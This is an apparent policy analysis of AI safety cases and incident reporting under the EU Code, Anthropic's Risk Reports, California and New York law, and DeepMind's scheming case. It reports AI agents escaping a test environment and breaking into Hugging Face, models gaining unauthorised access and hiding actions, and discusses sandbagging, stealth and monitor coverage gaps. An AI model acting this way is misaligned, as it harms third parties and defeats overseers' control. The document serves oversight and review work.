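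Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. The AI Office must receive the update within five business days after it is "confirmed", meaning the provider has given the approvals its own rules require. If a provider approves an update on Monday 7 December 2026, it can release the changed model that afternoon and has until Monday 14 December to get the update to the AI Office.

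The provider must separately review the Framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the Framework, or its adherence to it, has been seriously weakened.

The Code's rules are stricter than those in the other cases so far. The UN rules for driverless vehicles apparently let a manufacturer report a crash without revising its safety case, whereas the Code lists an incident as a reason to reopen the argument. The Code is weaker on measurement. Providers must monitor the model after release, and the suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for finding faults and log analysis. None of these needs a threshold, so a provider can comply without any safety performance indicators.

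### A model that gains new tools

Suppose a provider sets a tier for cyberattacks that begins at a score of 50% on a set of 200 tasks. The provider's safety margin is 10 points, so its justification relies on a score of 40% or less. The model solves 60 tasks, or 30%, and goes on sale.

A few months later, the provider wants to let the model run code and search the web. With these tools, the model solves 86 tasks, or 43%.

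| Claim | Before the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| The model has not reached the tier | Supported: 30% | Supported: 43% |
| The model is at least 10 points below the tier | Supported: 20 points below | False: 7 points below |
| The model refuses most harmful requests | Supported by tests | Stale, because the tests did not include tools |
| Outsiders cannot steal the model | Supported by a security review | Still supported |
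| The cyberattack risk is acceptable | Supported | No longer supported |

The claim about the margin fails, so the top claim fails too. The 43% score is below 50%, but it is only an estimate from 200 tasks. The usual 95% range is about 7 points in either direction, so the model's true success rate on tasks of this kind could be almost 50%. The margin has to cover this uncertainty, as well as skilled users who get more out of the model than the testers did.

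The new tools are a deliberate change in what the model can access, so the provider must complete a full assessment and an updated report before any customer gets the tools. If the provider concludes that the risk is not acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to hold back or restrict the release as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

If the model scores 36% with code but without web search, the provider could release only the code tool, and the original argument would hold again.

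The other is to release both tools with stronger safeguards, such as monitoring and user identity checks. These do not make the model less capable, so it may still score 43% without them. The provider would instead have to argue that the safeguards keep the risk acceptable even though the model is this close to the tier. The evidence would have to come from tests in which people try hard to defeat the safeguards.

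A provider might also want to cut the margin to 5 points. The Code does not prohibit this, but the provider would have to explain the change in the Framework's changelog and justify the new margin. An assessor should be suspicious if the provider reduces the margin in the same month that a model fails to meet it.

The original test may also have been at fault. Tests have to match how the provider expects people to use the model, including with any tools the provider is planning or considering. If the provider was already considering web search when it recorded the 30%, it should have tested the model with web search then.

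Suppose instead that nobody adds tools, but a customer finds a way of prompting the released model that raises its score to 43%. The same claim fails. This time no release depends on the updated report, so the provider only has to update it within a reasonable time. Measure 4.2 still requires the provider to restrict or withdraw the model if necessary, but does not specify a number of days.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

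In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). At least one other model involved was unreleased.

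The Code gives a provider five days to submit a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved. OpenAI publicly confirmed on 21 July that its models were involved, so the report was due by 26 July at the latest, a week before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

| What the Code would require | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
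| A first report within five days, covering the harm, the chain of events, the model and the response | OpenAI notified the AI Office |
| Further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final one within 60 days after that | No filing publicly known |
| An updated Model Report for GPT-5.6 Sol, if the incident materially undermined its justification | No filing publicly known |
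| A review of the Framework, if the incident probably shows that a model's risks are unacceptable | OpenAI announced a new internal framework for faster incident reporting, but no review under the Code is publicly known |

Providers send these documents to the AI Office in confidence, so the gaps in the right-hand column do not show that OpenAI failed to file anything.

Whether OpenAI had to update its Model Report depends on what it argued there. If it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol being unable to carry out such an attack, the break-in is a rebutting defeater. If it accepted that the model was capable and relied on safeguards for customers, the argument might still hold, provided the test ran without those safeguards. OpenAI would still need to explain this to the AI Office, because such an incident is one of the five listed grounds.

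Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the incident. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters argues that the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty because the test was internal and the model unreleased. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance replies in effect that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) also consider the incident reportable in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but warn that future ones may not be.

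Küsters has the better argument about the unreleased model but the weaker one about GPT-5.6 Sol. The Code is clearer for signatories because it covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. The exemption matters less for the safety argument than for the reporting duty, because if a model on sale has helped to break into another company, that is evidence about the model wherever the provider was running it.

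A second difficulty is the meaning of "serious incident". The Act lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds a reporting deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. A company could therefore argue that a cybersecurity breach that causes little damage is not a serious incident.

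OpenAI seems to have taken a narrow view of what it must report. It did not file formal reports on two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised forum. In the other, independent researchers said that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, notes that the Code's deadlines do not cover events like the forum incident.

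The update rule is broader than the reporting rule here because a near miss is a ground for updating the Model Report even if the provider owes no incident report. Either event might be a near miss, so anyone checking compliance should ask about both.

### What the provider decides, and who can check

A provider that sets its own tiers can choose ones that its model will pass. If the company in the example had started its tier at 70%, it would still have needed a new assessment and an updated report before releasing the tools. But a score of 43% would have been well below the tier, even allowing for the margin, so the company could have released both tools without stronger safeguards. Two companies can also use different task sets, in which case nobody can compare their scores. The AI Office can challenge the provider's justification, but the Code does not give it a number to enforce.

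The drafters knew they were leaving this open. The chairs wrote in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that it contained no key performance indicators and "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments". In the final text, Samwald and colleagues call the choice of the most effective safety methods "an evolving challenge" and want to leave room for better ones. This is a good reason not to fix a test score in a document that may last for years, but a weaker reason to have no common tests, since the AI Office could publish a list of tests and revise it each year.

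The provider also decides what counts as "materially undermined". If small upgrades raised the example model's score from 30% to 33%, then 36%, then 39%, the provider could decide each time that the change was not material and never do a full assessment. The six-month rule limits this drift, because a model whose abilities have changed no longer qualifies for the first exception. A provider can also remove most of the doubt by listing numerical conditions under Measure 7.2. Samwald and colleagues argue that flexible wording is justified because AI develops quickly, and they ask signatories to interpret the text in light of its purpose. But a company under pressure to release a model may not interpret that purpose well.

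The public cannot check either choice, because the full reports are confidential. Signatories publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The drafters' reasons are that full publication could expose commercial secrets or help people defeat the safeguards. The second reason is convincing for details of how a safeguard works, but much less so for where a tier is set or how large a margin is.

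That leaves a great deal to a small AI Office. The open letter of November 2026 points out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including test results. The Code also relies on providers to investigate their own incidents and analyse the causes. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, observes that the EU does not require an independent investigation.

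Outside evaluators are the main exception to this secrecy. Signatories must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator who measured 43% where the Model Report gave 30% could publish the difference, and the signatory would then have grounds to update its report.

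## Anthropic's Risk Reports and the laws that run beside them

Anthropic signed the EU Code and also has its own voluntary policy for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in September 2023. It publishes the assessments made under this policy with some redactions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

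The original policy paired capability levels with lists of safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development and deployment. In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic stopped using preset tests to decide whether a model had reached a threshold, because its most accurate tests changed too often. Instead, the company had to make an affirmative case that the model was far enough below the threshold.

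On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that ruling out one threshold for automated AI research was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

### From safety levels to strong arguments

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It replaced the list of safeguards for future capability levels with a recommendation that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each of four thresholds. Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), dated 8 July, keeps this structure.

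| Threshold | Argument recommended for every developer | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of others |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Keep its ASL-3 protections, such as filters on requests and answers, or improve on them |
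| AI can stand in for the few experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | The same, for well-resourced groups too | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses |
| A company relies heavily on AI that has access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge | The AI will not commit sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Describe capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk in its Risk Reports |
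| AI can replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress | No user, thief or insider gains significant help towards a catastrophe, and the AI has no dangerous goals | Security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and outside review |

Anthropic says it made the change mainly because lists of controls for future models proved too rigid, and because if one careful company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

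The middle column contains claims that a reviewer could challenge, which brings the policy closer to a safety case. But Anthropic commits to making these arguments only under certain conditions. For models that reach the automated research threshold, it promises a strong argument if it has a clear lead over competitors. If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments, it promises to match their reduction in risk. In both situations it would delay development if necessary.

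Williams and Freund also point out that the old policy required an affirmative case once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The new policy dropped this requirement, even though it otherwise moved towards arguments.

### What a Risk Report contains and when it is due

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report describes the company's models and practices as they stood on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly available model, as well as internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

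For each threat, the report must describe the evidence about the models, the safeguards and how well they work, and the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve the report. If the decision to proceed depends largely on other companies' models being just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve it.

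Anthropic must analyse a single model between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, and it then has 30 days from the finding to publish the analysis. The policy sets no deadline for reaching that finding, so a model could be in use for some time before the 30 days begin.

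Anthropic must also keep to the safeguards it has described, or track and report noteworthy departures. It can report only the departures it notices, and will generally do so in the next Risk Report, so readers may rely on an outdated description for up to six months.

### Sabotage in the February report

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the new policy. Its section on sabotage covers the risk that an AI model could use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. The argument focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

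| Link | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Policy threshold | AI that a company relies on heavily, with access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge |
| Claim 1 | Earlier models and the training process give little reason to expect dangerous goals |
| Claim 2 | Tests of the model's behaviour found no such goals |
| Claim 3 | The model could not have undermined those tests |
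| Claim 4 | The model has limited ability to reason unseen or carry out long tasks |
| Evidence | Tests of sabotage and hidden messages, exercises with models deliberately trained to misbehave, and studies of the model's inner workings |
| Safeguards | Monitoring of internal use, checks on code changes and security controls |
| Remaining risk | "Very low but not negligible" |

Claim 3 addresses the most obvious undercutting defeater, that a model with dangerous goals might behave well because it recognises a test. This is better than listing test results without addressing this doubt. The report also assesses eight ways sabotage could happen, such as hiding flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models.

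The argument depends on how people use the model. Anthropic considers serious harm very unlikely if people closely review the work of an unreliable model, but highly plausible if AI routinely does major technical work with very little oversight. The company could have tracked this with a safety performance indicator, such as the share of code changes that no person reads. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products. That does not show how much of the code people reviewed.

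### The same threat in August

In April, Anthropic published an analysis of a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company had seen earlier versions of the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks and, in rare cases, hide what they were doing. Anthropic rated the risk as very low, but higher than before.

The next full report came out on 14 August, with a coverage date of 15 July. It rated the risk as "low". It featured Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which the company did not plan to release, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported.

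Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August renames the threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and rebuilds the argument around eight claims. No heading in that chapter compares them with the old ones, so a reader has to work out the correspondence. It is roughly this:

| February | August |
|---|---|
| Claim 1, on earlier models and training | Claims 3.1 and 3.3 |
| Claim 2, on tests of behaviour | Claims 3.4 and 4 |
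| Claims 3 and 4, on undermining tests and unseen reasoning | Claim 1: models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Safeguards, with no numbered claim | Claims 5 and 6: harm is likely, or somewhat likely, to be mitigated |
| No numbered claim | Claim 2: expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| No numbered claim | Claim 7: the list of threats is sufficient |
| No numbered claim | Claim 8: risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low |

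The new argument is more complete. Claim 7, for instance, is that "there are no other ways", which Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to state explicitly. But Claim 1 no longer means what it did in February, so software that matched claims by number would link old evidence to the wrong claims. Giving each claim a permanent identifier would prevent this.

The August report also breaks the risk into factors. For each kind of misalignment,

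expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Several of the factors rely on Claim 1, so they are not independent. In an invented example, a kind of misalignment has a 1% probability and safeguards fail to prevent 20% of the harm. If models turn out to be good at acting covertly, tests may have missed the problem and monitors may miss the consequences. The probability might then rise to 5% and the unprevented share to 80%, which would make the expected harm 20 times larger. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic itself accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

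Anthropic attributed the higher rating to "recent incident disclosures" about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests, not to the failure of one of these claims, and wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", The Next Web reports. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three such incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. In another, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

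Raising the rating was sensible, but the argument now supports one rating and the conclusion gives another. A safety case would include the incidents as defeaters attached to particular claims, most naturally Claim 5, which relies on the company noticing misbehaviour. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic discovered its own three incidents only because events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review.

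Part of Claim 5 is that a model would need many attempts to cause serious harm, so monitors would probably catch at least one. If monitors catch each attempt with a probability of 20%, independently, they catch at least one of ten attempts with a probability of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

If all ten happen somewhere no monitor covers, the probability is zero. Another chapter of the August report shows that Anthropic had an unmonitored area.

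### The contractors' platforms

Anthropic's main safeguard against biological weapons is a set of filters that block dangerous requests and answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, a software setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging.

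The February report described the filters and the outside attempts to defeat them. That evidence was sound, but the report lacked a claim that the filters ran on all relevant traffic. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Change impact analysis could not have found the gap, because nothing had changed and there was no claim to mark as stale. Comparing the number of requests the models answered each day with the number the filters checked would have found it, provided the first count came from a system that the setting did not affect.

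After the discovery, Anthropic used another model to search the human side of every exchange. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from contractors whose job was to attack the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 of the contractors' transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Reading all 62 gives good evidence about those transcripts, but a clean sample of 30 is compatible with misuse in almost a tenth of the contractors' 378, by the arithmetic used for the tunnel camera.

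Anthropic then revised the February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from very low to low, and wrote that other unknown gaps of this kind now seemed more likely. This change is much easier to follow than the one for misalignment, because the August report identifies the missing assumption, the new evidence and the rating that was wrong.

Changes to the thresholds are harder to follow. In version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the threshold for new weapons at AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May the threshold has been AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, with damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold requires more capable AI but covers smaller catastrophes. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepts in the August report that its models may give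 relevant threat actors significant uplift, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. On the same evidence, they might have met the first part of the old one. Anthropic disclosed the revision in the policy's changelog and in a section of the report, but a reader who compares only the two conclusions would miss it.

### METR's reviews

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since the pilot. Its access and its conclusions have varied.

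| Review | Subject | Access and result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other material |
| March 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, separate from the Risk Report | Unredacted text and other material; METR found the evidence generally clear, but wanted more analysis in places |
| May 2026 | Automated research section of the February Risk Report | Non-public material; METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion |
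| October 2026 | Misalignment section of the August Risk Report | Anthropic's internal version of the report only |

The May review contains the sharpest disagreement. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that conclusion unsupported. This does not show that the risk was high, but the main task of a safety case is to support its conclusion. Anthropic proposed changes during the review, and METR (2026) published both its original assessment and an updated one that took the changes into account but kept the criticism. According to a story on Webull, Anthropic rated this risk as low in August, with less confidence than before, because its clearest tests no longer registered improvements in the models.

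Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on the company's text and called it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's check. A reviewer who has only the company's text can find a weak step in the argument, but can't discover that a filter was switched off unless the company has written it down. METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic has announced wider access for evaluators.

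Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos 5 review the chapter, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reports that this took 24 minutes. The review called the chapter largely faithful but criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also noted that some test material had leaked into training data, and objected to the complete redaction of an informative incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. The model had far more access than METR's reviewers, but unlike them it was not independent, because it was assessing an argument about itself.

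The policy makes outside review compulsory in two situations. One is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, which it had not done for the August report. The other requires both of these conditions:

- the report covers a model that has reached the automated research threshold;
- the redactions are so heavy that readers of the public version cannot judge the conclusions.

Anthropic decides whether a model has reached the threshold, and METR's strongest criticism concerned the company's reasoning about automated research. An error in that reasoning could therefore also remove the duty to have someone check for it. A review requested by the Trust can be private and limited to some sections, but one triggered by heavy redactions must cover every section. Reviewers in the
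second case could publish anything except confidential information, more freedom than METR had in October.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| Document | What it must cover | When it is due |
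|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Thresholds, safeguards, security, governance and the criteria that trigger updates | Yearly review; material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Transparency report | Summary of catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | At the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Summary for the state's Office of Emergency Services | Assessments of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
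| Incident report | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not require a safety case, and a developer can comply with a summary that leaves out the steps of the argument.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It likewise requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California normally sets.

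Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to meet these duties, and its scaling policy leaves statutory definitions to such documents. The two documents' lists of risks differ. According to Anthropic, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The scaling policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, nuclear threats or manipulation, but has one for automated research.

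### One test record, several documents

Williams and Freund consider the content of Risk Reports broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the EU Code require. A company would naturally reuse its tests. This creates a difficulty, because one piece of evidence then supports several claims with different definitions and deadlines.

Suppose a developer has a single record showing that its filters block most requests for help with chemical weapons, and then learns that the filters never ran on one platform.

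| Document | Claim that relied on the record | When the developer must correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report | The remaining risk is very low | Generally in the next report, up to six months later |
| California framework | The filters apply wherever the framework says they do | Within 30 days of changing the framework materially |
| California summary on internal use | Staff and contractors cannot easily misuse the models | In the next summary, usually within three months |
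| EU Model Report | The risk is acceptable | Within a reasonable time, if the discovery materially undermines the justification |

The developer needs links from the test record to all four claims. If each legal team keeps its own copy, one may correct its document while another still cites the old result. The public would have trouble noticing, because California's summary and the EU report are confidential.

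The developer also can't copy a conclusion from one document to another, because the documents define catastrophic risk differently. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's policy reserves the term for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A chemical attack that killed 80 people would meet California's definition but probably not Anthropic's. Filters that let through one malicious user in a thousand might be adequate under one definition and far too weak under the other.

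The solution is to store each test record once and write a separate argument step for every document that uses it. Each step should name the definition it applies and the version of the document. For example, the logs from the July incidents are evidence about misalignment under the scaling policy and about cyberattacks under the compliance framework. An engineer who corrected the logs would need to find both claims, even though the two documents use different headings.

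### Weaker commitments and fuller reports

Critics of the 2026 change focus on the pause. The earlier policy described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and the new one dropped this language. Williams and Freund think this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without publishing anything comparable in return. The new policy now only recommends that the industry protect model weights against theft by hostile states.

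Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. The old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones, so the promise was never unconditional. The company kept its existing safeguards, and its Risk Reports cover internal models and explain decisions to proceed. They would rather a company be honest about its limits than retain a promise it would break under pressure.

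The August report strengthens this defence. Anthropic disclosed the missing filters and corrected its earlier rating, and Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of Risk Reports. But he expects companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants much stronger reasons when a release is pending.

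Anthropic could answer much of this objection with little extra work. Whenever it changes a threshold, it could assess its models against both the old and the new wording in the next Risk Report. Readers would then know whether a model is below the threshold only because the wording changed.

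## Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming and its outside review

Anthropic's argument about misalignment relies partly on evidence that its models have no dangerous goals. In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case in which they assumed that their model Gemini 2.5 Pro might have such goals, and argued that it lacked the ability to cause severe harm by pursuing them.

The threat is scheming, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned objectives", meaning goals the developers did not intend. A scheming model might hide flaws in code, distort research or mislead decision-makers while appearing to do its job.

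### Two premises about ability

The argument has two premises:

1. A misaligned model can cause severe harm only if it has both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

Stealth is the ability to get round oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about the model's own deployment. If *H* stands for the ability to cause severe harm, and *S* and *A* for stealth and awareness at the required levels, the argument is

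*H* → (*S* and *A*); not (*S* and *A*); therefore not *H*.

This form is valid, so a critic has to attack a premise or the meaning of a term.

To support the first premise, the researchers cited expert opinion about awareness. For stealth, they compared the model with Google's employees. They argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need the same skill to succeed.

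Five tests of stealth and eleven of awareness address the second premise. In the stealth tests, the model has to reach a forbidden goal without raising suspicion. In one, it is a customer support agent that can work faster by breaking rules, while a separate system occasionally checks on it. In the awareness tests, the model has to notice something about its own set-up, such as a setting that limits the length of its answers. According to the safety case, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tests and failed the awareness tests.

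The second premise looks robust because the model only has to lack one of the abilities. Suppose each set of tests has a 10% chance of wrongly showing that an ability is missing. If the errors are independent, the chance that both sets are wrong is 1%. But a model might do badly on purpose (sandbagging), which would make both sets wrong at once. If sandbagging accounts for half of each 10%, the chance that both are wrong rises to about 5%.

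### Six reviewers and the Assurance 2.0 method

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published an outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, in April 2026. Six people worked on it for about a day a week over three months. One of the safety case's authors clarified the main claim before they started, and Google DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end. The team otherwise relied on public documents, whereas METR has had access to some non-public material in its reviews of Anthropic.

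The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, the approach that Bloomfield developed with Rushby. It aims for "indefeasible confidence", which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The team worked through seven steps:

1. They studied safety cases and the method itself.
2. Each member read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts.
3. They examined its scope, its purpose and the decision it was meant to support, then checked its notation and logic.
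4. They built a model of the system that the safety case was supposed to cover.
5. They brainstormed ways in which the system could cause severe harm and worked out four of them.
6. They weighed the evidence, checked the cited literature and looked for counterexamples.
7. They wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

Throughout, the reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the authors' natural tendency to look for evidence that it was safe. Many of the main doubts came up in the second step, once they pooled their notes. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing material. A regulator could therefore get much of the benefit by having experienced people read a safety case for a few days, provided it had the power to send the case back.

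The published list contains 20 defeaters, ten of which Google DeepMind had already noted in its safety case. The reviewers praise the company for this, for its clear argument and for making the tests public. But they object that it neither resolved those ten defeaters nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Links that the reviewers could not follow

| Link | In the safety case | What the reviewers found missing |
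|---|---|---|
| Decision | Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case | Whether anyone relied on it to approve deployment |
| Claim | The model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" | A definition of severe harm and a target for the risk |
| System | A model in "internal deployment" | Its tools, memory and permissions, who uses it and who oversees it |
| Argument step | The tests reflect the abilities that scheming requires | Reasons why failing the tests predicts failure in deployment |
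| Evidence | 16 tests of stealth and awareness | Links from tests to safety requirements, with the confidence each requires |
| Validity | "Immediate successors" within four months | Measurable conditions that would end it sooner |

The gap in the system row may matter most, because it affects what the tests can prove. The reviewers model the system as eleven components, including memory, access controls, monitors and the people who approve changes, but the tests examine only the language model at the centre. "Internal deployment" could also mean use within Google DeepMind or use by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain software that billions of people use.

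Google DeepMind had written elsewhere that severe harm means "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and that society should decide the threshold. That is reasonable, but a reviewer still needs a threshold, so Barrett and colleagues set their own at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The number of attempts at each test illustrates the missing link between tests and requirements. Google DeepMind's later report on Gemini 3 Pro gave results from 50 attempts at each test. A model with a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt has about a 60% chance of failing all 50. Judging whether 50 attempts are enough requires knowing how many opportunities the model gets in deployment and how likely a failed attempt is to alert someone, but the argument gives neither figure.

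### What the tests measured

Barrett and colleagues judged that the results moderately support the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on these tasks, but only weakly support the more important claim that it lacks the abilities in deployment.

Nine of the eleven awareness tests require the model to realise that it must change a configuration file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. A model could also fail because it gives up too early or uses its tools badly, even if it understands its situation. Two of the stealth tests provide real evidence for the safety case, and two count weakly against it. In one of the latter, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection, although this may measure persuasion more than stealth.

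Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* model card (February 2026) reports that the model succeeded almost every time on three awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. The company concluded that the model was still below the alert threshold because it did less well on the other tests. That conclusion is doubtful if the reviewers are right that most of the tests measure one ability. Near-perfect success on three tests suggests that the model has that ability, and its failures on similar tests may have some other cause.

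Under the original argument, a fully aware model is still safe as long as it lacks stealth. The reviewers want developers to show that a model lacks both awareness and stealth, because the deployment can provide some of what the model lacks. For example, a prompt may contain facts that the model could not have worked out. Under the reviewers' version, this gain in awareness would call the whole safety case into question.

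Sandbagging is a problem for either version. Google DeepMind acknowledged it but took no measures against it. The reviewers point out that this comes close to assuming the conclusion, because only a model with some awareness would sandbag. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a study of how Gemini models behave in simulated work, found that they sometimes recognise a scenario as a test and then usually act more safely. Tests about configuration files don't measure this form of awareness.

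### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The premise about stealth depends on the claim that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The safety case's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning, and they offer two counterexamples.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, a bad change passed through the company's normal controls without anyone needing to hide it.

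Knight's loss is less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so it does not refute the claim by their standard. The CrowdStrike outage probably does refute it, since the reviewers cite losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Their source's headline gives £2.3 billion as an upper estimate, but the outage was worldwide. It might not count under Google DeepMind's stricter wording, which refers to harm to humanity.

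The two accidents are weaker evidence about a scheming model. They show that oversight can miss a harmful change when nobody is trying to get one through. A saboteur could exploit this by making a harmful change look like an honest mistake, which might require much less than top human-level stealth. But a saboteur also has to conceal the planning and get past the checks on purpose. These two errors got past them by chance, and very few of the vast number of software changes that companies release go this wrong.

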